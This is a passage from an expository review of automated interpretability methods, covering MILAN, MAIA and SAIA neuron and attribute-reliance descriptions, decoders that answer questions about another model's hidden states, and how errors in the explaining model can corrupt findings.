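A caption can also describe one neuron across many images. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) introduces MILAN, a system that describes a neuron using the 15 images that activate it most. Everything in these images is masked except the regions where the neuron is active, and MILAN generates a phrase for what those regions have in common. It uses a modified version of the captioning model from *Show, Attend and Tell*, trained on 60,000 human descriptions of 20,000 neurons.

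A captioner left to itself tends towards vague phrases that suit many neurons. MILAN therefore scores a description $d$ of the image regions $E$ by

$$\log p(d \mid E) - 0.2\,\log p(d),$$

where $p(d)$ is the probability of the phrase for any neuron. Suppose "animals" has a probability of 0.10 given the regions and 0.05 in general, while "grass near animals" has 0.08 and 0.0001. The scores are −1.70 and −0.68, so the more specific phrase wins. Like contrastive decoding, this subtracts part of a language prior.

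Hernandez and colleagues first compared MILAN's phrases with human ones, using a text similarity score called BERTScore. For neurons in a ResNet that MILAN had not seen in training, it scored 0.35, compared with 0.27 without the subtraction and 0.25 for an older method with a fixed list of labels. Some failures were captioning errors, such as describing one neuron's regions, which included brass instruments, as "noodle dishes". *CoSy* (2024) adds that the need for a hand-labelled dataset limits MILAN on tasks beyond that data.

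Agreement with human descriptions doesn't show that MILAN's description of a neuron is complete, because both are based on the same 15 images. If the neuron also responds more weakly to something outside those images, both descriptions will omit it. Hernandez and colleagues call the comparison a sanity check and rely more on what the descriptions can be used for.

In one use of MILAN's neuron descriptions, a classifier was trained on photographs, half of which had the correct class name written in the corner. Its accuracy was 58.8% on test photographs with random class names, compared with 69.9% on photographs without added text. MILAN's descriptions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of 1,024 neurons. Deleting 13 of these raised accuracy by 4.9 points, while using the same ranking to choose from all neurons raised it by less than one point. The full gain depended on using the photographs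 with random class names to decide when to stop deleting; without them, the gain was 3.1 points. The descriptions helped to find neurons that reduced accuracy, although the experiment doesn't confirm that each description is correct.

### Agents that run experiments

MILAN only describes a fixed set of images. MAIA, a 2024 agent built on the vision-language model GPT-4V, also tests its guesses by writing short programs that fetch a neuron's top images, generate or edit others, and measure the neuron's response. If a neuron seems to respond to bow ties, MAIA can test images of a dog and then a child wearing one. It outputs a description and a short label. *AnyBottle* (2026) runs a version of MAIA on smaller local models and prompts it to conclude after 25 rounds.

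To evaluate MAIA's descriptions, another language model uses them to write prompts for images that should or should not activate the neuron. A good description produces a large difference in activation between the two sets. MAIA did better than MILAN on this test for every network tested. On artificial neurons with a known rule, such as responding to a dog only if a leash is present, human judges preferred MAIA's label to MILAN's 73% of the time and to a human expert's 53% of the time. MAIA still needed supervision because it sometimes showed confirmation bias toward its first hypothesis or based its conclusions on too few images.

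*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) introduces an agent called SAIA that tries to correct this. After SAIA concludes, for example, that a model detects teddy bears better in educational settings, it generates images of teddy bears with and without such settings. If the model's scores for the two groups are too close, SAIA looks for what went wrong and starts again. It usually finishes within two to four rounds. In the teddy bear case, the high-scoring images showed a child playing with the bear, so the first conclusion was too broad.

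Their benchmark comes closest to a proper changed-classifier test. It contains 130 models with planted dependencies of 18 types. Each one combines an object detector $O$ with a second detector that looks for an attribute:

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} O(\text{image}) & \text{if the attribute is present} \\ \alpha\, O(\text{image}) & \text{if it is absent.} \end{cases}$$

If $O$ gives a vase 0.8 and $\alpha$ is 0.25, a vase detector that depends on flowers scores 0.8 for a vase with flowers and 0.2 for an empty one. Another model could use the same vase detector with a different attribute, which would change the right explanation. Li and colleagues write that a higher $\alpha$ means a stronger dependence, but by their description of the calculation, it means a weaker one. SAIA's results improved with each round of reflection. But the planted rules are simple and easy to put into words, which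 may not be true of what an ordinary classifier has learned.

SAIA also reported that CLIP's image encoder relies on classrooms to recognise teachers, and that the object detector YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to find pedestrians. Nobody planted these dependencies, so there is no known answer to check the reports against. An image generator prompted for a teacher outside a classroom may also change the teacher's clothes, pose or age, and any of these changes could lower the score.

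### Questions about another model's hidden states

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) applied the format of visual question answering to hidden states. A second language model, the decoder, learns to answer questions about a target model from the target's hidden states. For example, the target might process an instruction to talk like a pirate, and the decoder has to describe the assistant's tone without seeing the instruction. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a commercial language model wrote the training instructions, questions and answers, and it is uncertain how well the decoder's skill generalises.

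Questions used to test this method can often be answered without the target's hidden states, just as visual questions can often be answered without the image. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested the method on facts such as the currency of a country named in the target's input. With Llama 3, the decoder averaged 64% accuracy, and so did an ordinary copy of Llama 3 that read the input text but received no hidden states. With Ministral, the decoder averaged 61% and the ordinary copy 68%. They also found that a decoder that knew facts the target did not would answer from its own knowledge, as a visual question answering model does when it relies on a language prior.

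A fairer test has an answer that isn't in the input. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders on about a million examples of several kinds and applied them to 20 models, each of which gave hints about its own secret word without ever saying it. The decoder named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. It could not have found the word by reconstructing the prompt, because the word wasn't there. As in the changed-classifier test, the right answer depended on which model supplied the hidden states. But the decoder was still usually wrong, and its wrong answers may sound as confident as its right ones.

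### When the instrument makes its own mistakes

When a vision-language model supplies the evidence about a network, as GPT-5 did when it judged the words that LatentLens returned, the model's hallucinations and language priors can cause errors in the finding. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) has a model describe features of its own image encoder. The method gives the encoder an empty image, adds one sparse autoencoder feature to its hidden states, and prompts the language model to describe what it sees.

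If the model answers "a traffic light", the added feature probably influenced the answer, but a baseline is needed because Asadi and colleagues found that models often describe images they were never given. Running the same prompt with no feature added, and again with a random direction of equal length, would show how often the model answers "a traffic light" without the feature.

Human agreement, prediction and intervention catch different labeling errors. Suppose a vision-language model labels a neuron "dogs" when the neuron responds to collars. If all the top images show dogs with collars, people will probably agree with the label. Predicting the neuron's activation on new images can expose the mistake, but only if some of them show dogs without collars or collars without dogs. If the new images come from a generator that puts collars on most dogs, they would hide the mistake. Deleting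 the neuron and measuring the loss on photographs of dogs might not reveal it either, if most of those dogs wear collars.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that a check must be able to refute the explanation. Using a different model as the judge helps, but two vision-language models may both infer a dog from a collar. SAIA's self-evaluation is better protected in one respect, because its scores come from the network under study. The same kind of language model still proposes the explanation and writes the prompts for the test images, so the remaining weakness is the choice of images. A person can check this by looking for dogs without collars among the images.
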